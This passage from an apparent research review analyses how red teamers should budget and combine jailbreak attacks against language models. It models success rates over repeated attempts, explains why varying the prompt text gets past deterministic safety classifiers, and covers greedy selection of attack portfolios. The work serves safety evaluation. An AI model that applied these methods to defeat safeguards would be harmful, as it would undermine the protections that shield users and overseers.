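| 15 | 52% | 56% |
| 100 | 65% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 90% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 75% | 93% |

The added text works well on many requests and almost never on many others, so more attempts achieve little once it has succeeded on the easy ones. Random changes have a lower average chance of success but leave fewer requests with a chance near zero, so more attempts keep succeeding on new requests.

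Zhang and colleagues found a larger reversal on Llama-3.1-8B, with a separate classifier screening each prompt before the model saw it. One attack rewrote the request in a fixed format and sent the same prompt every time, while the other made random changes. With one attempt, the fixed prompt succeeded on 26% of requests and random changes on 6%. With 100 attempts, the fixed prompt succeeded on 58% and random changes on 78%.

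The classifier always gave the same result for the same text, so a fixed prompt that it blocked once was blocked on every attempt. It let the fixed prompt through for only 60 of the 100 requests, and the attack succeeded on 58 of those. Random changes produced 100 different texts for each request, and the classifier let at least one through for 93 requests.

For the blocked requests, the chance of success was zero, which a Beta distribution doesn't allow. Feng and colleagues describe an extension for this case. If a share π of requests can never be broken, then

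ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α)),

and the curve levels off at 1 − π. In practice, a tester can't easily distinguish an impossible request from a very hard one. A request with a chance of 1 in 10,000 has a 90% probability of surviving 1,000 attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that repeated attempts may not be distinct. In an early version of their experiment, they sent a fixed prompt to a model with random sampling switched off. The responses all looked normal, but each set of 100 was essentially one attempt repeated. They now recommend counting the distinct responses to each request.

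### Tails across requests and tails within one

In the Beta model, differences between requests explain all the long waits, whereas Gomes and colleagues found long waits on single problems. Under the model, every attempt at a given request has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures, so restarting gains nothing.

What does change during a search is the tester's knowledge. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the first attempt on an unknown request has a 9% chance of success. After n failures, the tester should expect the next one to succeed with probability

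α/(α + β + n).

After 100 failures, the chance that the next try succeeds is about 0.4%. It is this low because the request is hard for the attack, not because the attack is stuck, so restarting would not restore the 9%. A different attack would still have a 9% chance if the requests that are hard for it are unrelated to those that are hard for the first.

Long waits within a single request do occur when a tester sends the same wording repeatedly. Hughes and colleagues found that a variation that had worked once worked only about 20% of the time when they sent it again. Biroli collected 300 responses to each of 100 variations of 400 requests. For any one request, many variations had a chance of working close to zero, and a few worked often. The chances across variations of one request again roughly followed a Beta distribution.

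On the smaller Qwen model, Biroli gives typical values of 0.41 and 8 for the two parameters of this distribution, for an average chance of about 5%. With those values, someone who sends one randomly chosen variation 100 times has about a 34% chance of never succeeding, compared with 0.7% for someone who sends 100 different variations. These rates use the lenient judge, so the real chances of harmful help are lower. This is the restart effect from the previous section with a cutoff of one attempt, so an attack that makes new random changes every time already gets the whole benefit.

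Hughes and colleagues tested three leading models with 500 attempts per request. Varying the text between attempts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating the original wording.

### Attacks that refine a prompt over many steps

Some attacks use the target's earlier responses to decide what to try next, so their attempts are not independent and the chance of success can change during a run. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, which scores each response for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and builds new prompts mostly from those whose responses scored highest. A search like that could settle early on an approach that looks promising but fails, much as a bad first choice can trap a backtracking solver. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues evidently anticipated this risk, because their attack always gives low-scoring prompts some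 chance of selection to keep the search from collapsing onto a single template.

If some runs get trapped in this way, several short runs can beat one long run on the same budget, as they did for the erratic solver in the previous section. But the chance of success could also rise during a run as the attack adapts to the target's responses, and restarting would then lose that progress. The results from Maple and colleagues in the first section give some support to this second possibility, since staying with the best version of an attack beat splitting the rounds among three versions. But three rounds are too few to reveal a long tail, and their comparison changed the version of the attack as well as restarting it.

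The experiments by Feng and colleagues and by Biroli can't settle whether jailbreak searches have these long waits, because both used independent attempts. Biroli says that the model does not describe attacks that refine a prompt step by step. The right experiment would follow Gomes and colleagues by running the same refining attack hundreds of times on one request, each time from scratch, and recording how many steps each run takes. A tester should restart the attack if runs become less likely to succeed the longer they go on, and otherwise has no reason to.

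### What a second attack can add

When attempts are independent, a portfolio can therefore gain only from differences in which requests are hard for each attack. The Beta model can estimate that gain. The calculation below extends the model to two attacks and is not a result from Feng and colleagues.

Suppose that a tester has 1,000 attempts per request and two equally strong attacks, A and B, both with α = 0.4 and β = 4. Using all 1,000 attempts on A leaves 10.7% of requests unbroken. With 500 attempts, either attack alone leaves

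1.69 × 500^(−0.4) ≈ 14.1%.

If the two attacks fail independently, both fail on 14.1% × 14.1%, or about 2.0%, of requests. In that case, splitting the budget cuts failures by four fifths.

If instead each request has the same chance θ of success per try under both attacks, all tries in the split budget fail with probability (1 − θ)^500 × (1 − θ)^500 = (1 − θ)^1000. This is the same as using A for every try, so the failure rate stays at 10.7%.

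Real pairs of attacks will mostly fall somewhere between these cases. Let X be the probability that a given request survives 500 attempts with A, and Y the probability that it survives 500 with B. The portfolio's failure rate is the average of X × Y over all requests, which is

mean(X) × mean(Y) + r × sd(X) × sd(Y),

where r is the correlation between X and Y across requests and sd is the standard deviation. With the numbers above, this comes to

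failure rate ≈ 2.0% + r × 8.7%.

A correlation of 0.5 gives a failure rate of 6.3%. Since the correlation cannot exceed 1, an even split between two equally strong attacks never does worse in this model than one attack alone. A negative correlation, where each attack does best on the requests that are hard for the other, would bring the failure rate below 2.0%.

A second attack can help even if it is weaker than the first. Suppose B has α = 0.2 and β = 4, so that it breaks only 5% of requests at one attempt and 68% at 1,000. If the requests that are hard for B are unrelated to those that are hard for A, splitting the budget evenly leaves only 5.2% unbroken, about half as many as A leaves alone. But if the same requests are hard for both and B is never better than A on any of them, the split leaves between 10.7% and 14.1%. In the worst case, B's 500 attempts break no additional requests, and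 the split leaves 3.4 points more unbroken than giving A the whole budget.

The possible loss is small because A's second 500 attempts would have added few successes. It is larger when the budget is small. If the tester has only 10 attempts per request and wastes five, the success rate falls from 41% to 29%.

A second attack is even more valuable when it can break requests that the first never can. Suppose again that A and B are equally strong, but that each never works on 10% of requests. A alone then leaves 19.6% unbroken after 1,000 attempts. If the two sets of impossible requests are unrelated, and so are the attacks' chances of success on the rest, the portfolio leaves 5.1%. If both attacks fail on the same 10%, for instance because they run into the same filter, the portfolio leaves 11.8%, and more attempts with A and B can't bring that below 10%.

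All these results depend on r, which a tester can estimate only from an attack record that covers both attacks.

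## When does a mix of attacks beat the best one on the same budget?

On a fixed budget, every attempt a tester gives to a second attack is one fewer for the best attack. Switching helps only if the second attack is more likely than the best attack to break the requests that are still unbroken. Its success rate over the whole test set matters much less, because most of its successes may be on requests that the best attack would break anyway.

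### Moving one attempt at a time

Suppose a test set has two equally large groups of requests. On each attempt, attack A has a 50% chance of breaking a request in the first group and a 1% chance in the second. Attack B has chances of 2% and 30%. Over the whole set, a single attempt succeeds 25.5% of the time with A and 16% with B, so A is the best single attack. The budget is four independent attempts per request.

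Four attempts with A break 1 − 0.5⁴ = 94% of the first group but only 1 − 0.99⁴ = 4% of the second, an average of 49%. Two attempts with each attack leave 0.5² × 0.98² = 24% of the first group and 0.99² × 0.7² = 48% of the second unbroken, so the mix breaks an average of 64%.

Now suppose B's chances are 30% and 0.5% instead. Its overall success rate barely changes, from 16% to 15%, but it now does best on the same requests as A. Two attempts with each attack cover only 45% of requests. The table shows every way of dividing the four attempts.

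| Attempts with A and B | B strong where A is weak | B strong where A is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 49% | 49% |
| 3 and 1 | 60% | 47% |
| 2 and 2 | 64% | 45% |
| 1 and 3 | 59% | 43% |
| 0 and 4 | 42% | 39% |

The fourth attempt shows why the results differ. After three attempts with A, the second group makes up 89% of the unbroken requests. Another attempt with A would break 6.6% of those remaining requests, compared with 26.8% for the first version of B and 3.9% for the second.

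In general, let a_i and b_i be the chances that one attempt with A or B breaks request i, and let q_i be the chance that the request survives all the other attempts in the budget. Moving one attempt from A to B raises coverage if

Σ q_i b_i > Σ q_i a_i,

where the sums run over all requests. The weights q_i are largest for requests that the rest of the budget rarely breaks. If B is worse than A on every request, the inequality can never hold. If B is better on some, the result depends on how many of those requests are still unbroken.

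The benefit of a mix also depends on the budget. With a single attempt, A is the right choice in this example. B is the better choice for the second attempt because it adds 15 points of coverage, while A would add 13. But 400 attempts with A alone would cover 99% of requests, so B could add at most one point. The mix gains most at budgets in between, unless there are requests that A can never break.

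### Union coverage of several versions of one attack

Maple and colleagues measured some of the largest reported gaps between the best single attack and a union of attacks. They tested two attacks on small open models, using 100 HarmBench requests in the same proportions across seven categories of harm as the full list. They judged the responses with HarmBench's own classifier.

Their first attack, described in the first section, uses one model to rewrite prompts for another. Its three versions differ in the instructions given to the rewriting model. The second, an encoding attack, teaches the target a made-up code and then sends the request in that code. It has two adjustable parameters, and six values of each gave 36 settings, each tried once per request.

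| Attack and target | Best version | Union of all versions | Union if successes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting (3 versions), Mistral-7B | 69% | 88% | 93% |
| Rewriting (3 versions), Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| Encoding (36 settings), Mistral-7B | 81% | 100% | over 99.9% |
| Encoding (36 settings), Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 85% | 96% |
| Encoding (36 settings), Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 43% | 64% |

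The last column comes from multiplying the versions' failure rates, as in the first section, and is not a result from Maple and colleagues. On Mistral-7B, for example, the three rewriting versions failed on 47%, 45% and 31% of requests, so by that calculation all three would fail on about 7%.

Maple and colleagues interpret a union well above the best success rate as a sign that the versions are complementary. But the union had three times as many attempts as the best rewriting version and 36 times as many as the best encoding setting. They ran each version only once, so they did not test the best one with as many attempts as the union. For the rewriting attack, they chose single runs to keep repeated sampling from affecting the comparison between versions, but a union of several runs still benefits from repeated attempts.

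The observed unions are at or below the figures calculated by assuming independent failures, so the versions tended to fail on the same requests. Repeated runs of one version would also tend to do this, so the extra versions can still be useful if three different versions overlap less than three runs of the best version would.

How much repeating one attack helps depends on the correlation φ between two of its runs across requests, which is 1 if both runs break exactly the same requests and 0 if their successes are unrelated. Suppose the best rewriting version succeeds on 69% of requests per run and its chances vary across requests as in the Beta model of the previous section. By a rough calculation, three runs would then cover 97% of requests if φ = 0, 88% if φ = 0.37, and 81% if φ = 0.62. Repetition alone would match the observed union at φ = 0.37. At φ = 0.62 it would fall 7 points short,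 and differences between versions would have to explain the gap.

Maple and colleagues did not measure φ, but Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, estimated it at 0.62 for a different attack, a genetic search that makes new prompts from the most successful earlier ones. They ran the search three times on each of 100 requests to the open model Vicuna-7B. Nobody has shown that the rewriting attack behaves similarly, but if it does, some of its gap comes from differences between versions.

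Repeated attempts could explain the encoding results just as easily. If the best setting breaks a request on 8% of attempts, it has a 95% chance of breaking it at least once in 36 attempts. On Mistral-7B, the best setting missed 19 requests with one attempt at each. With 36 attempts at each, it might have broken most of them.

Trying settings indiscriminately also wastes attempts. The 36 settings had an average success rate of 16% on Mistral-7B, so a tester with one attempt per request would succeed about five times as often with the best setting as with one picked at random. For 95% of requests, at least one of six settings that shared a value of one parameter worked, and adding the other 30 settings raised that figure by only 5 points.

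### The control that would separate diversity from repetition

The missing control is to run the best single attack repeatedly, with new random choices each time, until it has used the same budget as the whole portfolio. If the portfolio still succeeds on more requests, the difference comes from the variety of its attacks.

The tester should choose the best attack on a separate set of requests. Of 36 settings tried on the same 100 requests, the one with the highest success rate probably owes some of its lead to luck. The attack's random choices should also change the text from one attempt to the next. In one experiment, *Depth, Not Breadth* made 100 attempts per request against a screening classifier and packaged the request the same way each time. Repeating the same text succeeded on 13 of 100 requests and varying it succeeded on 57, so a control that only repeated one text would have made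 almost any portfolio look good.

Recording many runs of every attack on every request lets a tester compare all possible mixes without running each one. If an attack broke a request in k of M recorded runs, the chance that n runs drawn at random from them all failed is

C(M − k, n) / C(M, n),

where C(M, n) is the number of ways to choose n runs from M. Zhang and colleagues use this formula for a single attack. For a portfolio of independent attacks, the tester multiplies the results for its members on each request and then averages over requests.

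Suppose a record has 20 runs of each of two attacks, A and B, on each of two requests. A broke the first request 5 times and never broke the second, while B broke the second 10 times and never broke the first. B is the better attack overall, so it serves as the control. Four attempts with B would have a 96% chance of breaking the second request and none of breaking the first, for an average coverage of 48%. A portfolio of two attempts with each attack would have a 45% chance of breaking the first and a 76% chance of breaking the second, for an average of 61%. Both averages can be calculated from the same record.

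The comparison also needs enough requests. Suppose a portfolio breaks 88 of 100 requests and repeated runs of the best attack break 81. The portfolio might break 11 requests that the repeated runs miss, and miss 4 that they break. If the two approaches were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 12% of the time. With 400 requests and the same proportions, it would happen less than 0.1% of the time.

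### Experiments that include repetition

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of repeated attempts being mistaken for a better method. An earlier paper reported that an attack succeeded on 89% of requests just by changing a model's sampling settings, such as how randomly it picks words, while a gradient-based attack succeeded on 31%. But the first attack had 392 attempts per request (8 responses at each of 49 settings), and the second had one.

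Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two chat versions of Llama 2, with 49 responses per request at every setting. On the larger model, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly every setting. Repeated attempts made success much more likely, especially at settings with more randomness. At those settings, more requests had a small chance of success on each attempt, which could make at least one success in 49 attempts likely.

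They then sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had a reported success rate of 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, although a different judge scored it. The 83% probably overstates the danger, because many of the requests are mild. When Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten from the political activities category, they found only one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied.

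Nguyen and colleagues still found a large effect from repeating plain requests to the same model when they used a stricter judge and a different set of 50 requests. No plain request succeeded on the first attempt, but half succeeded within 100 attempts, though an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. The best of eight jailbreaks succeeded on 30% of requests with one response per request. A portfolio of those eight could easily have beaten the best of them and still done worse than sending each plain request 100 times.

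Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may refuse more consistently. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on later models. It compares five attacks that take several turns of conversation, using 159 HarmBench requests and targets that included GPT-5. One attack succeeded on 81% of requests to GPT-5 under the limits in its original paper, but on only 46% when every attack had at most 10 exchanges with the target. Another attack succeeded on about 24% to 25% under both sets of limits. Much of the first attack's apparent lead therefore came from a larger budget.

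The same team also tested whether a tester needs a collection of strategies. One attack used a fixed strategy and relied on random variation between runs, while the other used a new strategy from a prepared pool for each run. The fixed strategy reached a high success rate within the first few runs and the pool improved more gradually, but they ended at about the same level. This comparison is close to the repetition control, and it showed no final advantage for variety. However, the attacks also wrote their prompts in different ways, so the fixed-strategy attack may have made up for its lack of variety by writing better prompts. The two attacks may also have succeeded on different requests, in which case a portfolio of both could still have beaten either one.

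### How much different attacks overlap

The correlation between two runs of the same attack gives a baseline for judging how much two different attacks overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed use the figure of 0.62 to judge whether pairs of defences fail on different requests, and it can be used the same way for attacks. If a second attack has the same success rate as the first, it adds more than a rerun only when its correlation with the first is lower than the correlation between two runs of the first.

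Published attack success rates (ASRs) rarely show whether a mix of attacks beats the best single one on the same budget. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops AI tests, acknowledges that a reported ASR may reflect just one configuration of an attack, but keeps the measure because it is widely used and easy to interpret. It also defines ASR as a share of responses, which doesn't show how many different requests a set of attacks breaks in total.

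Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, report overlap more directly. They ran eleven encoding attacks on models that accept both text and images, behind a defence that tries to decode each request before screening it. For 18% to 27% of requests, depending on the screening model, the same attack was the only one that worked, so a tester who left it out would have missed them. A second attack was the only one that worked on another 6% to 13%, and for each of the other nine the figure was at most 6%. But some attacks may have failed on these requests by chance, and repeated runs would be needed to find out.

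Switching to a different attack can help more than making more attempts with the same one. With a classifier guarding Vicuna-7B, Alotaibi and Ahmed's genetic search succeeded on 3% of requests. A second attack, in which a model rewrites its own prompts, succeeded on 19% with one thirtieth of the search budget. This is good evidence that the two attacks have different strengths, but it doesn't show that a tester should mix them, because the rewriting attack might be the best choice for every attempt against that classifier.

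Individual success rates limit what a portfolio can gain, because an attack cannot add more requests than it breaks. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models agreed. On Claude Opus 4.8, an attack that searches a branching tree of prompts succeeded on 8.5% of requests. Six fixed ways of disguising a request together produced 80 jailbreaks in 46,956 attempts. Even if each of those 80 was on a different request that tree search had missed, they would add only one percentage point. On Claude Fable 5, the limit is 0.2 points.

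A mix could help more against the newer Fable 5.1. Tree search succeeded on 8.8% of requests, and a single persuasive rewording succeeded on 7.6%. Together they could cover from 8.8% to 16.4% of requests, depending on how often both succeed on the same ones.

The variety of an attack's prompts is a poor guide to how often it succeeds, let alone to how well it complements another attack. *OpenRT* (2026), which describes an open-source toolkit for red teaming, reports that one attack with very similar prompts succeeded on 97.5% of requests to GPT-5.2, while a tree search with much more varied prompts succeeded on 11.0%. Adding the tree search to the first attack gains nothing if it succeeds only on requests where the first attack also succeeds.

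*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that when computing power is fixed, a red team can often raise its success rate by relying on a few strong strategies, at the expense of diversity. The paper suggests favouring diversity when the prompts will be used to train a safer model. That is a reasonable use of a varied set of attacks, but it is a different aim from breaking the most requests.

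Even when there is a good case for mixing attacks, it doesn't justify giving each one an equal share of the budget. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* compared spreading attempts evenly over known jailbreaks with methods that learn which ones work and use those more often. The learning methods consistently did better, including when the tester could make several passes over the requests.

### Why every attack's cost needs the same unit

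The example at the start of this section assumed that an attempt with B uses as much of the budget as one with A. Suppose that the budget allows four attempts with A, and that B is strong where A is weak but uses twice as much per attempt. Two attempts with A and one with B then cover 53% of requests, compared with 49% for A alone. If B uses three times as much, the mix can include only one attempt with each, and its coverage falls to 41%, below that of A alone, although the overlap between the attacks has not changed.

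The condition for switching therefore has to compare successes per unit of cost. If c_A and c_B are the costs of one attempt, moving a small part of the budget from A to B helps when

(Σ q_i b_i) / c_B > (Σ q_i a_i) / c_A.

An attempt is a poor unit of budget because its size varies widely between attacks. In Franco's tests, an iterative attack could send the target up to 96 prompts per attempt, stopping early if it succeeded, while persuasion sent one. On Opus 4.8, the iterative attack succeeded in 7.7% of attempts and persuasion in 3.0%, but persuasion may well have succeeded more often per prompt. Franco abandoned the iterative attack on Fable 5.1 because of its cost.

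Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of attempts could reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses, and one that hides the request in a story succeeded on 32% with one response. When both were limited to five responses, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the story attack rose to 66%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Even with the same response limit, the attacks' total budgets differed, because the rewriting attack made extra model calls to revise its prompts and check for refusals.

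Counting only queries to the target favours attacks that do most of their computing on other models. Hu and colleagues allowed their attacking model to generate 10,000 prompts and used a small open model to screen them. Few of those prompts need to reach the target, so the attack uses few target queries but much more computing. Gradient-based attacks that prepare a prompt on one model and send it to another have the same advantage.

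The right unit for the budget depends on what limits the test. If the target's owner restricts how many requests an account can send, the budget should be counted in queries. If the limit is money, the cost should include the attacking model, the target and the judge. Companies usually charge for model use by the token, a small piece of text, so token counts are a good basis for calculating the cost, but a token from a large model can cost many times more than one from a small model. Recording each model's tokens separately lets later testers recalculate the cost when prices change.

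## How are the members chosen from records of past attacks?

The tester searches a record of past attacks for the set that together breaks the most requests within the budget. The standard method is greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the attack that breaks the most remaining requests per unit of budget. The resulting set is provably not far from the best possible on the recorded requests, but this guarantee doesn't extend to new requests, and using a small record can lead to a very poor choice of attacks.

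### What a record has to contain

*Jailbreak Foundry* provides such records for 30 published attacks. Fang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks using AI agents that read each paper, wrote the code and checked it against the paper, which took 28 minutes per attack on average. They first ran each attack under the conditions of its original paper. The success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but only because high and low results cancelled out. Individual rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average, and ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above. Fang and colleagues also reworked an attack only if it fell more than 10 points short, which pushes the 0.26-point average up.

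An attack's recorded success rate may be low because someone reimplemented it badly. For five of the attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions built from the paper alone with versions built with access to the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it.

In their comparison of 10 models, success varied widely. The table shows the attacks' success rates on three of them.

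| Model | Average | Lowest | Highest | Attacks that never succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79% | 50% | 100% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.1 | 30% | 0% | 94% | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 0% | 82% | 15 of 30 |

One attack, which disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it in steps, reached an 82% success rate on GPT-OSS-120B. A tester who tried a few other attacks could easily have concluded that the model was safe.

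The best kind of attack also differed between models. On GPT-5.1, attacks that sample many variations averaged 51%, and attacks that revise the prompt using the target's replies averaged 27%. On GPT-4, the same two kinds averaged 45% and 72%. A ranking based on GPT-4 results would therefore have favoured the kind that did worse on GPT-5.1.

These rates don't show which requests each attack succeeded on, and each attack ran at its default settings, so some had much larger budgets than others. But the software saves the cost and a trace of every attempt, so anyone who runs it can compile a fuller record.

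A usable record of a run includes the request, the exact versions of the attack and of the target with its defences, the judge's verdict, the resources used, and when the attack first succeeded. An attack that succeeded on its 37th query would have failed with a budget of 30 queries and succeeded with 40, as long as it doesn't plan its search around the size of the budget. Saving the responses lets a better judge score them later. Randomised attacks need several runs per request, so collecting records takes a lot of compute. Running each of 30 attacks 20 times on each of 100 requests against each of 10 models takes 600,000 runs.

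Choosing a portfolio requires running every attack on the same requests, including those that another attack has already broken. Records from ordinary red teaming often lack some of these results. To save money, a team may try attack A first and use attack B only on the requests that A failed to break. B's success rate then comes only from requests that are hard for A, and the records don't show whether B could have replaced A.

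### Ranking compared with greedy selection

Suppose a record covers four attacks and ten requests.

| Attack | Requests it breaks | Success rate | Queries per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 6 | 60% | 100 |
| B | 1 to 5 | 50% | 50 |
| C | 7 to 9 | 30% | 20 |
| D | 6 and 10 | 20% | 40 |

If the tester can use two attacks and ignores cost, a historical ranking selects A and B, which together cover the same six requests as A alone. Greedy selection also starts with A, but then adds the attack that covers the most requests A missed. B covers none of them, D covers request 10, and C covers three, so greedy selection adds C, and the pair covers nine requests.

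Counting queries changes which attacks are chosen. Per 100 queries, A breaks 6 requests, B breaks 10, C breaks 15 and D breaks 5. The cost-aware rule therefore picks C first and B second, which leaves only requests 6 and 10. D breaks both with 40 queries, whereas A breaks one with 100, so D comes third. This portfolio leaves out A, the attack with the highest success rate, but covers all ten requests with 110 queries, while A and C cover nine with 120.

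*ALIBI* (2026) gives a real example of this kind of selection, though its attacks are not jailbreaks and target AI systems that look for security flaws in code. It tested ten types of attack on 512 combinations of flaw and detector, and at least one type worked in 433 of them. The first greedy pick worked in 367 of those 433 (85%). The next four added 36, 16, 7 and 3, bringing the total to 429 (99%). The third pick had the lowest success rate in its family of attacks, but it worked on flaws where the higher-ranked ones repeatedly failed.

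Ranking does less harm when it is done separately for each problem, but this requires good predictions. Lindauer, Hoos and Hutter, in *From Sequential Algorithm Selection to Parallel Portfolio Selection*, predicted which solvers would do best on each new problem and ran the top few side by side, without considering whether they tended to fail together. With four processors, their best method was on average 12 times as fast as the best single solver.

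Greedy selection can also miss the best set. Suppose attack X breaks requests 1 to 5, Y breaks 6 to 10, and G breaks 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. If the portfolio has room for two attacks, greedy selection takes G first because it breaks the most requests. Adding either X or Y then brings the total to eight, while X and Y together would break all ten.

With a small library, a computer can avoid this problem by checking every possible set. There are only 142,506 ways to choose five attacks from 30. But if each attack can also have one of eight budgets, there are 240 options and more than 6 billion sets of five, so a shortcut becomes useful.

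### Why greedy selection can't do very badly

The guarantee for greedy selection follows from diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. Let f(S) be the union coverage of a portfolio S, and let L be a larger portfolio that contains all of S. Then for any further attack a,

f(S ∪ {a}) − f(S) ≥ f(L ∪ {a}) − f(L).

In words, an attack adds at least as much coverage to the small portfolio S as to the large portfolio L. This holds for each request separately. Attack a adds a request to the coverage of L only if a breaks it and no member of L does. Then no member of S breaks it either, so a also adds the request to the coverage of S. Averaging over all requests gives the inequality.

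Now suppose greedy selection has built a portfolio with a total cost of K, and let f* be the highest coverage that any portfolio can reach at that cost. Partway through, the greedy portfolio covers some smaller share f. Adding every member of the best portfolio would raise coverage to at least f*, for a cost of at most K. By diminishing returns, the separate gains of those members add up to at least f* − f, so at least one of them must gain (f* − f)/K or more per unit of cost. The greedy pick does at least as well. A pick that costs c therefore closes at least a fraction c/K of the gap, and after all the picks the remaining gap is at most

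f* × (1 − c₁/K) × (1 − c₂/K) × … ≤ f*/e,

where e is about 2.718. The last step uses the fact that 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), and that the costs add up to K. So greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible coverage. For two picks with equal costs, the product gives a stronger bound of 75%. In the example with X, Y and G, greedy selection reached 80%.

The guarantee compares greedy selection with the best portfolio that uses no more queries than greedy selection actually used, which may be well below the budget. Suppose the budget is 100 queries, attack E breaks 2% of requests with one query, and attack F breaks 90% with 100. Greedy selection picks E first because it covers more requests per query, and F then no longer fits in the budget. The resulting portfolio covers only 2% of requests. The guarantee still holds, but only because no other portfolio could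 have done better with a single query.

A simple safeguard is to compare the greedy portfolio with the best single attack that fits the budget, and keep whichever covers more. If every candidate fits the budget by itself, this always gives at least 31% of the best possible coverage. The greedy portfolio and the first attack that didn't fit in the remaining budget would together reach at least 63%, so one of them must reach at least half of that alone.

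### AutoAE and AutoAttack

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) uses this method to test image classifiers. An attack on a classifier makes tiny changes to a picture until the model mislabels it. Testers usually measure the attack's computation in iteration steps, the number of times it calculates how to change the picture. The paper's method, AutoAE, builds portfolios, which the paper calls ensembles.

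AutoAE chooses an attack and its number of steps together. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty portfolio.
2. For every attack and every allowed number of steps, work out how much success the pair would add per step.
3. Add the pair with the highest value, unless it adds nothing or would exceed the total budget. In either case, stop.
4. After stopping, remove any pair if the portfolio also includes the same attack with at least as many steps.

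AutoAE can calculate every gain from stored results. Liu and colleagues chose from 11 attacks with eight possible step counts each, using 5,000 training images and a limit of 1,000 steps. AutoAE made seven additions for one type of image change and ended with four attacks after the clean-up. For the other type, it made five additions and ended with three attacks.

The AutoAE paper proves the 63% guarantee and also states one about speed, citing earlier work by Streeter and Golovin for the proof. If the members run in the order in which AutoAE picked them and the budget is unlimited, the average number of steps to a success is at most four times the lowest possible. In the example with ten requests, if each attack finishes its queries before the tester sees the result, the order C, B, D takes 63 queries per request on average, compared with 132 for trying the attacks in order of success rate.

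Both guarantees apply only to the images or requests in the record and to the target that was attacked. A portfolio that reaches 63% of the best possible coverage on that record could do much worse on other inputs or against another target.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is the best-known portfolio for testing image classifiers. They chose its four fixed attacks by hand, picking ones that work in different ways. Both of AutoAE's portfolios did better than AutoAttack on new images for the models they were built on, and Liu and colleagues also tried them unchanged on 45 other defences. But choosing by hand has the advantage of not using a record of past attacks, so chance patterns in such a record can't affect the choice.

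Jailbreak testers often choose in a similar way. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* sorts published attacks by how they get around a model's safeguards and aims to include at least one from each branch of its classification. It keeps the list of attacks secret, so outsiders can't check how much the attacks overlap. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) groups similar attacks and keeps those with high success rates from each group. This avoids choosing five versions of the same idea, but attacks that work differently may still break the same requests. In the example with ten requests, A and B could belong to different groups.

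### Training new members to fill the gaps

Greedy selection needs a list of candidates, but many solvers have so many adjustable settings that nobody could list or test every version. The same is true of attacks in which another model writes the prompts, since each small change to that model's instructions creates a new version.

Lindauer, Hoos and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Construction of Parallel Portfolios via Algorithm Configuration*, dealt with this by searching for one new member at a time. Their method, ParHydra, first uses an automatic tuning program to find solver settings that do well across the training problems. It then keeps that solver fixed, searches for a second one that improves the pair as much as possible, and adds later members the same way. Because the first solver already handles many problems, the search for the second concentrates on those the first handles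 badly.

The alternative is to tune all the members at once. Tuning eight copies of the solver Lingeling, which has 118 settings, means searching over 944 settings together. On 300 test problems, the portfolio that Lindauer and colleagues tuned this way failed to finish 52 within the time limit, compared with 55 for ParHydra's. With another solver, clasp, the jointly tuned portfolio failed to finish 98 and ParHydra's 96. Neither difference was statistically significant, and ParHydra used about half the computing time.

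ParHydra has no guarantee like AutoAE's, because the tuning program may not find the best addition at each step. It can also start with a generalist when two specialists would have been better together, as greedy selection did with X, Y and G.

Another approach is to divide the training problems into groups and train a solver for each, but the right groups can be hard to find. *Automatic Construction of Parallel Portfolios via Explicit Instance Grouping* (Liu, Tang and Yao, 2018) gives an example with four problems, where one setting suits problems 1 and 2 and another suits 3 and 4. If the groups are {1, 3} and {2, 4}, training may produce the same solver twice.

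Their method, PCIT, starts with random groups and adjusts them during training. After each round, it finds the problems that their group's solver handles badly and moves them to groups whose solvers a statistical model predicts will do better. It does this three times before the final training round. The next table shows how many test problems each kind of eight-solver portfolio failed to finish in time. Two of the tests used satisfiability problems, and the other two involved finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

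| Method | Satisfiability, one solver type (1,000 problems) | Satisfiability, several types (300) | Routes, one type (1,000) | Routes, several types (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tuned solver | 383 | 71 | 565 | 455 |
| Random groups, never changed | 234 | 44 | 110 | 105 |
| Groups of similar problems | 227 | 43 | 121 | 99 |
| ParHydra | 235 | 40 | 107 | 85 |
| PCIT | 181 | 35 | 87 | 86 |

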